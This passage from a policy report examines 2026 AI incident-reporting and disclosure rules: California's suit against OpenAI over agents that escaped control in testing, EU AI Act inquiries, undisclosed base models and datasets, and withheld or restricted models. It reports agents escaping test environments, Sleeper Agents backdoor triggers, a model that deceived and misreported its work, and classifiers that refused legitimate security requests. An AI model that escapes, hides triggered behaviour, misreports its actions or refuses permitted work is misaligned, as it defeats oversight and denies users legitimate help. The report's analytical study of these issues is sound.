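State attorneys general acted without waiting for a new law. On 24 August, Alabama's attorney general announced a subpoena to OpenAI over the breach (*Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, served a subpoena on 30 September and sued the company on 16 November.

The caption of Bonta's complaint cites California's Unfair Competition Law and its public-nuisance law, not SB 53. Under either law, the state can sue over incidents that cause no injury and less than a billion dollars of damage. Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested dangerous models under strict control, while it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. On this theory, the misleading assurances and poorly controlled tests are the violations, whether or not OpenAI had to report the breach.

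The state is asking each of two OpenAI entities to pay $2,500 per violation of the Unfair Competition Law. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the total would be $400,000, though it could count violations differently. Bonta's other demands could cost OpenAI much more. He wants a court to order changes in how OpenAI develops and tests models and to make it give up any profits from the alleged violations.

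Bonta also says OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua reports that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. If both numbers are right, OpenAI had left at least 53, or about two-thirds, undisclosed. This is better evidence of how often a developer fails to disclose incidents than a watchdog's allegation, because it includes incidents that outsiders had not discovered.

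The numbers, however, come from one side in a lawsuit, and many of the incidents may have been minor. A developer that monitors its models closely will also find more incidents than one that does not, so Anthropic's three cases do not show that its models escape less often than OpenAI's.

According to the complaint, OpenAI refused to give investigators details of all the incidents it knew about. Bonta says it answered the subpoenas with blog posts, other public information and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that the suit singled the company out for a problem every major AI lab had identified (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). He also pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published, and said the company would continue to share information with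 Bonta's office.

If Bonta's account is accurate, OpenAI resisted a subpoena within months of asking for a stricter law. These actions are compatible, because the subpoena exposed only OpenAI's incidents, while a new law would expose those of every large developer.

### The first EU inquiries

OpenAI notified the European Commission of the Hugging Face breach, which the Commission confirmed on 23 July, according to EFE's *Bruselas dice que tiene "buena colaboración" con OpenAI tras su incidente cibernético*. In The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, Commission officials say that OpenAI and Anthropic both told them about their incidents before disclosing them publicly. The two companies were therefore more open with the EU than California law required them to be with the state, even though the EU's AI Office could not enforce the rules on general-purpose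 models until 2 August.

Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that the AI Act did require OpenAI to report the breach, but might not require it to report future incidents. In September, a Commission spokesperson said OpenAI had filed no formal report on a later incident, known as "RubyGems", although the AI Office knew about it and was in contact with the company. The Act requires developers to report "serious incidents" without undue delay. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* notes that it is not entirely clear how serious an incident must be, so the missing report does not prove a violation.

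#### Requests for information

The AI Office first used its new powers in late August, when it sent formal requests for information to AI developers. It most likely sent them on 24 August, the date that Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers, gives in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq gives 29 August, but that must be too late, because Borak (2026) had already reported the requests on 26 August in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*.

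In the safety requests, the AI Office asked how developers secure their models, what independent outside evaluations they arrange and how they monitor models after release. It asked developers of models with systemic risk extra questions about the duties that apply only to them. It also sent separate requests about training data. News reports say that more than 30 companies received requests, but Mondaq gives that figure for the training-data requests alone, so it is unclear how many companies had to answer on safety.

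Mätzler says the AI Office titled each letter a "simple request for information". The AI Act distinguishes this from a request by formal decision, which puts more pressure on a company to answer. According to Mondaq, a company need not answer a simple request about certain AI systems, but it risks a fine if its answer is misleading. For general-purpose models, Mondaq says, ignoring a request or answering it inaccurately can bring a fine as large as one for breaking the rules themselves.

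According to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026), a request for information is a preliminary step and does not mean that the Commission suspects a particular violation. If the answers are inadequate, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself, require the developer to fix problems and, in serious cases, restrict the model in the EU. On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said the Commission could also withdraw or recall models in extreme cases. It had not previously raised a recall in public in connection with specific incidents, according to Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026).

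#### Whether the AI Act covers tests

The names of two recipients, OpenAI and Anthropic, became public in October (AWP, *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*). Hardwareluxx, citing Euronews, reports that the Commission had found the companies' voluntary answers about the hacking incidents insufficient and wanted more detail about their security, outside evaluations and monitoring.

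Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act applies to these incidents. The Act generally exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, though not tests in real-world conditions. The models were in test environments, and at least one of OpenAI's was unreleased, so some experts think the exemption covers what happened. A Commission official replied that the Act could apply if a model escapes from a test and affects the EU market.

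The official's reading would make the exemption depend on the effects of a test instead of its purpose. A developer could then start a test that the Act does not cover and have to report once a model escaped. The experts' reading would leave some of the most dangerous models outside the Act at the stage when developers often run them with fewer safeguards. By the time of the October reports, the Commission had asked only for information and had not found a violation or imposed a penalty.

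## Supplied models, datasets and software: what AI developers disclose

Most AI products contain models, datasets and software from other firms, and few rules require developers to name these components. They are also harder to check than ordinary software libraries.

### Why AI components are hard to check

Engineers can read a software library's source code and use a scanner to check the library's name and version against public lists of known flaws. But a model's weights are billions of numbers, which show neither the data the model was trained on nor everything it will do. *AIBoMGen* (2026), which proposes a tool for recording how developers train their models, notes that users find it difficult to learn where, how and on what data a model was trained.

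Testing a supplied model can miss behavior that was deliberately hidden in it. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the behavior. A buyer who didn't know the trigger could test such a model for weeks and find nothing wrong. If a trigger can be any three words from a vocabulary of 50,000, there are 125 trillion possible triggers.

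People can read the contents of a dataset, but it may be too large to read in full. At one item per second, a person would need nearly 160 years to look at five billion items. Sampling works badly when the dangerous items are rare. If one item in a million is illegal, a random sample of 100,000 has only about a 10% chance of including at least one.

A buyer can confirm that it received the right file by computing a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. But a hash cannot show that the original was safe, and *Driving AI Transparency*, a memo from the Institute for Security and Technology (Friedman and Leiserson, 2026), points out that very large datasets are difficult to hash.

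In the earlier model of checking costs, problems like these push a firm toward using a component unchecked or dropping it.

### Cursor's unnamed base model

Cursor, a company valued at $29.3 billion, sells a tool that helps programmers write code. On 19 March 2026 it launched a model called Composer 2 and described it as "frontier-level". The announcement did not mention that Cursor had built Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5, an openly available model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

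According to VentureBeat, a user known as Fynn discovered this within hours by intercepting the tool's network traffic, which included a model identifier containing "kimi-k2p5". Cursor's previous model had blocked this kind of interception, and Cursor soon blocked it in Composer 2 too, so outsiders probably could not use the same method to identify the base of a later model.

Cursor quickly confirmed the finding. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) quotes co-founder Aman Sanger, who called the omission "a miss". Another executive said about a quarter of the computing behind Composer 2 went into the base model and the rest into Cursor's own training. Moonshot said Cursor had used Kimi through an authorized commercial partnership with Fireworks AI, a hosting company. Cursor kept Composer 2 on Kimi and promised to name the base model next time.

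#### Which duties applied

California's SB 53 almost certainly did not apply. Composer 2 would have made Cursor a frontier developer only if Cursor itself had used more than 10²⁶ operations. Cursor did three times as much training as Moonshot, so Moonshot would have had to use more than 3.3 × 10²⁵ operations to train Kimi K2.5. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per active parameter per token. Kimi K2.5 has 32 billion active parameters, so Moonshot would have needed about 170 trillion tokens, several times what developers of open models usually report. Even if SB 53 had applied, it would not have required Cursor to name the base model.

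AB 2013, California's training-data law, probably did apply. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that the law covers anyone who substantially modifies a publicly available system, including by fine-tuning it. But AB 2013 requires disclosure about datasets, so a company could describe its own training data in full and still leave out the model it started from.

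European law may have required Cursor to disclose more. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a firm that modifies a general-purpose model becomes the provider of the modified model if the extra training takes more than a third of the computing used to train the original. Cursor's extra training took about three times the computing used for the original. If Composer 2 counts as general-purpose despite its focus on coding, Cursor owed documentation and a public summary of its training content for the EU market, although the Commission could not enforce those duties until August.

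Cursor's clearest obligation to credit Moonshot may have come from Kimi's license, which allows commercial use but has attribution terms. VentureBeat questions whether Cursor originally met those terms.

#### Why Cursor used Kimi and did not say so

Cursor had few alternatives comparable to Kimi. VentureBeat reports that Meta had delayed its largest open model indefinitely and that Google's open models were much smaller. OpenAI's open model uses only 5.1 billion parameters at a time, about a sixth as many as Kimi. The component model predicts that a firm with such poor substitutes will keep the component.

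VentureBeat suggests two motives for Cursor's silence. Investors valued Cursor as a research company rather than a reseller of other firms' models, and some customers care whether a product has Chinese components. Cursor has said only that it made a mistake. Its published explanations address how much of the work was its own but do not show whether it had tested Kimi for hidden behavior.

### Reasons for avoiding Chinese models

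A firm may avoid Chinese models for several reasons, and testing addresses only some of them. For example, Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told a US Senate hearing in May 2025 that Microsoft did not let employees use the app made by DeepSeek, a Chinese company, because of the risk that data would go to China and that propaganda would shape the answers. But Microsoft had already offered DeepSeek's R1 model to its cloud customers after safety testing. When Microsoft runs the weights on its own computers, users' data need not go to China, and Microsoft can test and modify the model.

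Sometimes a customer or a government excludes a whole class of suppliers, however well their products test. Friedman and Leiserson cite an American law that requires government contractors to certify that they use no hardware components from three named Chinese companies. If a software firm drops Chinese models to satisfy a similar contract clause, its withdrawal is not a response to a reporting duty.

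Better alternatives could also lead firms to stop using Chinese models. NVIDIA released a 120-billion-parameter open model in March 2026, along with its training data and methods, and several American companies began building it into their products. If firms switch as such alternatives improve, that will not prove that the Chinese models were dangerous.

### LAION-5B: withdrawn, cleaned and reissued

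A supplier can also withdraw a dataset before checking it, as the German nonprofit LAION did with LAION-5B. Published in 2022, LAION-5B was a list of more than five billion links to captioned images. Developers used parts of it to train Stable Diffusion, one of the first popular image generators. In December 2023, researchers at the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that the links led to more than a thousand confirmed images of child sexual abuse.

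LAION took the whole dataset offline. In August 2024 it published a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, after removing 2,236 links, or about one in 2.5 million. It found them by comparing the dataset with lists of known abuse material from child-protection organizations. A random sample of 100,000 links would have had only a 4% chance of including any of them. The lists make it practical to check billions of items, but they miss any image that nobody has reported.

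LAION kept billions of harmless links offline for about eight months because of a few thousand suspect ones. A researcher who stopped observing in early 2024 would have wrongly classified this response as pure withdrawal. The withdrawal was also incomplete, because LAION could not recall copies that others had downloaded or undo the training of existing models.

No reporting requirement prompted these steps. *What Data Was Your AI Trained On?* (Whitmer and Rashkovich, 2026) points out that the public knows about the abuse images only because outsiders could inspect the dataset. Developers can avoid such scrutiny by keeping their datasets closed, which gives them a reason to do so.

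### California's training-data summaries

AB 2013 requires a developer to post a "high-level" summary covering 12 topics. They include:

- the sources or owners of the datasets
- the number of data points, for which a range is enough
- whether the data contain copyrighted or personal material
- whether the developer bought or licensed the data
- when the developer collected the data
- whether the developer used synthetic data

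AB 2013 does not define "high-level" and has no enforcement mechanism of its own (Crowell & Moring, *California’s AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure by January 1, 2026*, 2025). The state would probably sue under its Unfair Competition Law, and its Justice Department has asked for money to monitor compliance.

According to *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026), OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had all posted disclosures by the time the law took effect or soon after. Anthropic gave the most detail and tried to cover every required topic. Google posted a brief statement for all its generative AI services, from advertising to YouTube, and acknowledged that it might train on copyrighted data and consumer information. OpenAI posted a short summary that grouped the data for all its systems into broad categories, such as public material, partnerships, users and synthetic data.

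The same paper concludes that none of these disclosures is specific enough to protect personal data and copyright or to change how developers use data. An illustrator who reads that a company trained on public internet data still doesn't know whether the data included a particular drawing. But AB 2013 does not clearly require that level of detail, so a vague summary may be lawful.

Smaller companies may copy the leading companies' vague disclosures. The law firm Goodwin (2026) observed that many developers appeared to be waiting for the leading companies to publish before deciding what to write. If a regulator accepts the first short summaries, they could become the standard for other developers.

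The UK's experience suggests that regulators can get developers to disclose more by pressing them individually. The UK's privacy regulator examined ten developers, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and DeepSeek. It found vague language, such as statements that training data "may incidentally include personal data", and information scattered over several documents. TLT's *ICO Secures Data Protection Improvements From Leading AI Developers* (2026) reports that all ten have made or promised improvements, though promises are weaker evidence than revised documents.

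### xAI's suit against the law

xAI, since renamed SpaceXAI, sued on 29 December 2025, three days before AB 2013 took effect. It makes three arguments:

- The law forces it to speak about how it builds its models, which violates the First Amendment's protection of free speech.
- The law makes it give up trade secrets, which amounts to taking its property.
- The law is too vague for a company to know what it must disclose.

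California replies that the summaries are factual product information, like an ingredient label, and that xAI has not identified any specific trade secret it would have to publish. xAI says that competitors could learn which data to collect from even a partial list of sources. According to Whitmer and Rashkovich, xAI also argued in the lower court that consumers do not care about training data. Rashkovich works for a group that filed a brief against xAI.

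In March 2026, the lower court refused to block California's AI training-transparency law while xAI's case continued. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) reports that the judge criticized xAI for relying on "generalizations and hypotheticals". xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, which heard the case on 18 November. *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law* (Atkins, 2026) reports that the judges seemed skeptical of xAI's position and mentioned their court's recent decisions upholding disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change. However, one judge asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. As of 28 November, the court had not published a decision, and the law remained in force.

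The outcome could also affect the laws on dangerous capabilities. xAI wants the court to apply "strict scrutiny", which would require California to show that the law is closely tailored to a compelling interest. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* warns that a broad ruling on those terms could threaten SB 53 and its counterparts in New York and Illinois. Even the lower court's intermediate test would give companies firmer grounds to sue. A win for xAI on trade secrets or vagueness would probably do less damage to the other laws.

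### Europe's missing summaries

The EU requires a more structured summary than California does. Providers fill in a three-part template covering the model and the general type of data, the individual data sources, and how they processed the data. The level of detail varies by source to protect trade secrets, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The duty began in August 2025 for new models, and providers of models already on the market have until August 2027 to comply.

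In January 2026, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz searched for published AI Act summaries of training content for *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (2026). They found none from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI, but found four from smaller organizations and a similar document from Microsoft that did not claim to be an AI Act summary. They scored each one on up to 242 points, giving more weight to important questions. "Transparency" measures whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct, and "usefulness" measures whether readers can find and understand it.

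| Model | Publisher | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | 93% | 97% |
| Bielik v3 | SpeakLeash | 88% | 71% |
| Bria 3.2 | Bria AI | 87% | 95% |
| SmolLM3 | Hugging Face | 83% | 86% |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | 33% | 25% |

The high scores show that small teams can fill in the template well. SpeakLeash, a Polish open project, described Bielik as a fine-tuned version of a Mistral model, the kind of information Cursor left out. Microsoft answered a question about public data with a general statement that it follows privacy law. But it released Phi-4 before August 2025, so the model's low score does not mean the company has missed a deadline.

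These scores measure only the documents, so an evaluator could not detect a dataset that a provider had omitted. Some publishers also had an easier task. Bria AI, for example, trained only on licensed data, for which the template requires little disclosure. By contrast, a company that scraped copyrighted books would expose itself to lawsuits by listing them.

In *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) reported in March that the leading developers still had not published summaries. They suggest that the companies were taking advantage of the year between the duty taking effect and enforcement starting. Google and OpenAI had told Euractiv that they were still working out what the rules required.

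OpenAI and Google had both posted training-data statements for California by January, but neither had posted an EU summary by March. They hold the same data in both places, which makes it less convincing that they were unable to produce the EU summaries. However, California could already sue them and accepted a few paragraphs, while the EU required them to fill in a detailed template and could not yet impose fines. Either difference could explain why they complied only in California.

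#### Requests to more than 30 companies

In August 2026, the AI Office asked more than 30 companies for their missing training-data summaries and for details of how they comply with copyright law. According to Mondaq, these companies had also not taken part in informal compliance talks with the AI Office. The figure may therefore leave out some companies without a summary, because a developer that had joined the talks could have avoided a request without publishing one. The recipients were not necessarily all breaking the law, since some may offer only models whose summaries are not due until 2027.

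In October the Commission was reviewing the replies, some of them from Chinese companies, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026).

The next cases may come from complaints by firms that build on general-purpose models. These firms can formally complain to the AI Office if a model's provider withholds documentation they are entitled to, and Mätzler reports that the office has opened a reporting channel for them. Complaints would help the office find poor documentation that isn't public because providers give it only to their customers. But a small firm may hesitate to report the only supplier that meets its needs.

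### A list of components for AI systems

A software bill of materials (SBOM) lists a product's components, so a company can search for a flawed library across all its products instead of investigating each one. In May 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the G7 countries published guidance on extending these lists to AI. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group recommends about 50 fields in seven groups. The table shows them for LarchCode, an invented coding assistant that a company made by fine-tuning another firm's model.

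| Group | Fields | Invented entry |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata | 10 | List written by Larch Software on 3 June 2026, after the final build |
| System | 9 | Coding assistant with one model and a search database; sends queries to an outside host |
| Models | 13 | LarchCode 1, fine-tuned from OpenBase 70B; hash of the weights; license requires attribution |
| Datasets | 10 | Two million code reviews from customers, containing some personal data; base model's data unknown |
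| Infrastructure | 2 | Software libraries needed to run the model; link to a hardware list |
| Security | 4 | Access controls and input filters; link to known vulnerabilities |
| Performance | 2 | Resisted 94% of attempted manipulations in tests; available 99.9% of the time |

If Cursor had published such a list for Composer 2, the entry on the model's origins should have named Kimi. But the guidance is voluntary and focuses on cybersecurity. It has no separate field for dangerous-capability tests, although a developer can link to a system card that reports them. The working group also considered adding a field for how independently a system can act, but decided against it.

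#### How reliable ordinary lists are

Component lists have gaps even for conventional software. Yu and colleagues ran four popular SBOM generators on 7,876 open-source projects in *On the Correctness of Metadata-Based SBOM Generation* (2024). All four missed some components, and their lists were inconsistent with one another. A company can therefore produce a list in good faith that omits a library an attacker exploits.

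Governments have since asked for better lists. CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)*, which the American cybersecurity agency wrote with partners in more than a dozen countries, adds hashes, licenses and a digital signature. Under it, whoever writes a list should also mark missing information as unknown. A signature proves who wrote the list and that nobody has changed it, but not that the list is complete.

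#### Why suppliers do or do not produce them

Friedman and Leiserson say that some companies already sell tools for making AI component lists, and that more than one major government contractor claims to keep such lists internally. The contractors consider this good practice and may expect the government to require it. A list can also help a supplier answer customers' questions more cheaply.

Most of the memo covers the obstacles suppliers face. Nobody has agreed on a list's minimum contents, and Friedman and Leiserson consider some of the G7 fields, such as "security controls", too open-ended to fill in consistently. A supplier may have to prepare a different version for each customer, and few customers require one at all. Many of the largest model developers treat their training data as a trade secret, so the entries on data origin will often be blank for the most widely used models. Friedman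 and Leiserson argue from experience and did not survey suppliers. Friedman led the US government's work on ordinary SBOMs, so he has a stake in the idea's adoption.

The memo recommends agreeing on a short common list while governments and customers start requiring suppliers to track their components internally. Suppliers would have to answer questions about a component when a new danger emerged, and record what they did not know. In the component model, a common format would lower every buyer's cost of checking. But if suppliers keep their lists private, buyers must rely on the suppliers' assurances, which carries some of the same risks as contract cascading in ordinary supply chains.

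### Silence about components does not rule out checking

In the public record, AI developers more often stay silent or disclose vaguely than check or withdraw what they use. Cursor did not name its base model, California's summaries identify only broad sources, and the largest developers did not provide a detailed account when Europe first had the chance to see one. The best-documented case of withdrawing a component and then checking it is LAION-5B, an open dataset from a nonprofit that had no duty to report.

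That imbalance may reflect what outsiders can see more than how carefully firms choose their components. A developer could test a supplied model for months without publishing the results, or replace a Chinese base model with an American one without announcing it. A browser can show which vendors a website uses, but AI products rarely reveal their components this way, and Cursor closed the gap that had let outsiders identify Kimi.

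The reporting duties also give developers more reason to stay silent about a questionable component than to stop using it. A developer that can meet California's requirement by listing a few broad categories gains little by dropping a questionable dataset, because its summary would look much the same. More specific rules would make it harder to stay silent, but could also make dropping components more attractive. Comparing dated component lists from before and after such a rule would help researchers tell whether developers had disclosed more or dropped components.

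## Withheld models and restricted capabilities: is reporting the cause?

Outsiders can see more of what developers do with their own models than with third-party components, because developers often announce decisions about their models. In 2026, after California's SB 53 took effect in January, OpenAI shelved a model shortly before its planned launch and let only approved customers use its models' hacking capabilities, and Anthropic paused the general release of its newest models.

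That timing alone does not show that the reporting duties were the cause. A convincing case would also need evidence that comparable developers not covered by the duties carried on as before, and a document in which the developer gives the duties as a reason.

### Four kinds of retreat

A developer can withhold a model from the public, keep a product out of one jurisdiction, remove a subject from a model's training data or answers, or limit a capability to approved users.

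Suppose 1,000 people want a model's help with virology, and five of them are dangerous. Removing virology from the model is withdrawal, because all 1,000 lose that help. If the developer instead checks each applicant accurately, the 995 who aren't dangerous can still get help. This is case-by-case verification, applied to customers instead of suppliers.

Withholding a model from the public counts as verification if the developer tested the model and shelved it because of the results, and as withdrawal if the developer abandoned a whole line of models untested. Keeping a product out of one country is withdrawal from that country, even if people elsewhere can still use it.

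### How OpenAI restricts hacking skills

OpenAI began limiting hacking skills to approved users in February 2026 with GPT-5.3-Codex. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) explains that OpenAI rated the model "high" for cybersecurity risk because the company could not rule out high capability. The model was the first to pass OpenAI's thresholds on all three sets of tests, which covered hacking competitions, flaws in web applications and multi-step attacks on a simulated network. OpenAI did not consider this proof of high capability, because the simulated network lacked the defenses of a well-protected target. The company took a less cautious approach to long-range autonomy in the dispute over the same model's safeguards.

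The restrictions work in stages, most of which OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, a help page for developers, describes. Suppose a security engineer asks the model to break into the engineer's own test server:

1. OpenAI has trained the model to refuse clearly malicious requests, such as stealing passwords. This request could be legitimate, so the model may agree to help.
2. Automated classifiers look for signs of suspicious cyber activity. If they flag the request, OpenAI sends it to GPT-5.2, an older model that is worse at hacking. The engineer still gets an answer, but from the weaker model.
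3. If the classifiers keep flagging the engineer, OpenAI may send everything from that account to the weaker model, according to Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI Cyber Safety*.
4. The engineer can regain the stronger model by verifying their identity online, or the employer can apply for the whole team. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* describes this program as a way to put stronger cyber capabilities "in the right hands."

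The third stage is the crudest because the engineer also loses the stronger model for harmless work. The border banks that closed an account after a set number of suspicious-activity reports took a similar approach. OpenAI said in February that it planned, in most cases, to check individual requests instead of whole accounts.

Goldman (2026) reports in *OpenAI's new model leaps ahead in coding capabilities* that OpenAI also delayed full access through its API, the interface that lets developers run a model automatically and at scale. The delay was a temporary withdrawal, since it affected both harmless and dangerous developers.

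#### How many legitimate users were blocked

OpenAI acknowledges on its help page that the classifiers may flag legitimate work but does not say how often. It expected the restrictions to affect "a very small portion of traffic". In *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one user complained that false alarms were locking people out, but a single complaint can't show how common the problem was.

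Even if classifiers block only a small share of traffic, most of the blocked requests could be legitimate. In a hypothetical example, 1,000 out of a million requests are malicious, and the classifiers block 90% of these and 1% of the rest. They would block 900 malicious requests and 9,990 legitimate ones. That is only about 1.1% of all traffic, but about 92% of the blocked requests would be legitimate.

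OpenAI has published figures on how often its models complete advanced hacking requests. In August it divided its cybersecurity program, Daybreak, into two tiers. Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders its general-purpose models, and Daybreak Red adds models trained specifically for security research. Shivam (2026), in *OpenAI expands Daybreak with GPT-5.6-Cyber model as AI cyber breaches surge*, gives the results of OpenAI's internal test:

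| Model | Access | Requests completed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Daybreak Blue | 2% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | Daybreak Red | 95% |

These percentages don't measure how often users are wrongly blocked. According to Shivam, the test requests involved tasks such as bypassing a login or chaining several flaws into one attack, and OpenAI may have good reason to refuse most people help with these. TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* instead describes them as requests that defenders usually make. If that is right, the standard safeguards block much legitimate work. The article also quotes OpenAI admitting that security researchers had met "persistent refusals" from the earlier cyber model.

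The table does show that approval alone is not enough to get help with advanced requests. Defenders in the Blue tier get help with only five more of these requests per thousand than ordinary users do. Blue is meant for other work, such as reviewing code and analyzing malware, and getting help with advanced requests depends mainly on admission to Red.

#### What approval costs

Applicants must prove their identity and sign legal statements about how they will use the models. OpenAI also said it would require hardware security keys for individual accounts from 1 September, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Expands Daybreak Cybersecurity Programme, Launches More Permissive GPT-5.6-Cyber Model* (2026). These steps are easy for a large security company but more of a burden for a hobbyist who finds flaws in free software.

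OpenAI reduces the amount of checking it does itself by working through partners such as Accenture, IBM and CrowdStrike, which can use the models on their customers' behalf without giving those customers access. One approval can therefore serve many customers, much as one smelter audit serves many manufacturers, but OpenAI then depends on how carefully each partner checks its customers.

Approved users may also give up some privacy. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance*, reports that OpenAI told Daybreak Blue members in the autumn that it would use data from sessions on their personal accounts to improve its models, even if they had opted out of sharing. Security researchers objected that OpenAI could use their work to compete with them. OpenAI then said that members could still opt out of training, and that it would use the data only to prevent abuse.

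OpenAI released the newest model, GPT-6 Cyber, first to a limited number of Red customers in November, with extra identity checks and monitoring. It has kept selling hacking capabilities while checking buyers more closely, as the component model predicts for a capability that earns too much to remove.

### Biology: refusals and missing training data

For biology, the GPT-5.3-Codex system card gives refusal rates on tests, not on requests from working researchers. One test asks about the practical laboratory know-how that someone would need to make a biological weapon. The share of questions that each model refused, or answered only in a deliberately limited way, varied widely:

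| Model | Refused or limited answers |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex | 6% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 30% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.1% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 8.3% |

OpenAI treated its GPT-5 models as high risk in biology and applied corresponding safeguards, so the large difference between the two GPT-5.2 models probably comes from how OpenAI trained them, not from different reporting requirements. On all the other tests, every model refused or limited fewer than 4% of answers.

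When OpenAI decides whether a model has crossed a danger threshold, it counts a refusal as a correct answer. Otherwise, a developer could train a model to refuse questions about viruses and then report that it scored badly on virology.

Removing a subject from the training data goes further, because even approved users can't use a skill the model never learned. The Arc Institute, a nonprofit research organization, did this with Evo 2, a DNA model it released in February 2025. To reduce the risk of misuse, it left out the genomes of all viruses that infect eukaryotes, which include animals, plants and fungi. The exclusion covered viruses dangerous to people but also many that infect only plants, so it was withdrawal in the strict sense.

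Evo 2's developers planned to publish its weights, which helps explain the choice. Once anyone can download a model, its developer can no longer check individual users. OpenAI likewise filtered dangerous biological material out of the training data for the open models it released in August 2025. But it targeted harmful content rather than removing all biology, so its approach falls between verification and withdrawal.

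### Models withheld in 2026

In early August, OpenAI paused activities related to GPT-6 Astra because it couldn't rule out that the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in well-defended systems, according to Engadget's *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model*. Fadilpašić (2026) reports in *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* that OpenAI released the model about a month later.

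OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October but shelved it on 28 September. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests and sometimes misreported what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorized tasks and telling users about its work. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* adds that the model gave up less easily on hard tasks than earlier models, so OpenAI passed up an improvement by shelving it.

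This looks like verification, because OpenAI tested one model, disliked the results and kept developing the same model line. It released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. According to OpenAI's announcement, the new model scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks.

SB 53 gives developers a reason to keep a worrying model in-house, because they report the risks of in-house use only in confidence. But OpenAI probably did not shelve GPT-6.1 Astra to hide the test results, since it told the public what was wrong with the model.

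#### Anthropic's pause

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had recently paused the general release of new frontier models. Anthropic did so because it had found that its misuse classifiers, automated filters that detect harmful requests, were "not yet at the standard" that more capable models require (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). The company had also limited employees' use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring.

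Anthropic separately postponed the early training of its next model from November to January. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company is using the time to move technical staff to safety work and protect its model weights from theft. Amodei said no particular security or safety risk prompted this delay.

Critics suspect the timing was commercially motivated. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, eleven days before the essay. Tech Trenches' newsletter article *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that the company had released Claude Opus 5.5 in September and new versions of its Fable and Mythos models on 9 November, so its main products had arrived on schedule. Anthropic's share price rose by about 7% on the day of the announcement, though index funds also had to buy the stock that day.

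The same article gives some evidence that the training delay was real. Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its October stock-market filing, where a false statement could bring legal liability. Outsiders still cannot verify the original start date or when training begins.

Commercial timing may explain how Anthropic publicized its caution, but it explains the release pause less well, because the pause delayed some launches and the income from them. The recent releases did make the pause cheaper. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the commentator Zvi writes that Anthropic sometimes accepts a short-term disadvantage to do the right thing and sometimes does not, and that outside pressure on its choices is not always obvious.

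### Two models withdrawn under export controls

*OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (Winnipeg Free Press, 2026) reports that Anthropic took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline days after releasing them, to comply with a US government directive that barred foreign nationals from using them. An October analysis by Lawfare, a legal publication, says the Commerce Department used its export-control powers on 12 June and that the models returned on 1 July.

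The directive concerned only foreign nationals, but Anthropic removed the models for everyone, probably because it could not establish every user's nationality within days. If so, it withdrew them because checking each case was too slow or too expensive, which is the reason the component model suggests.

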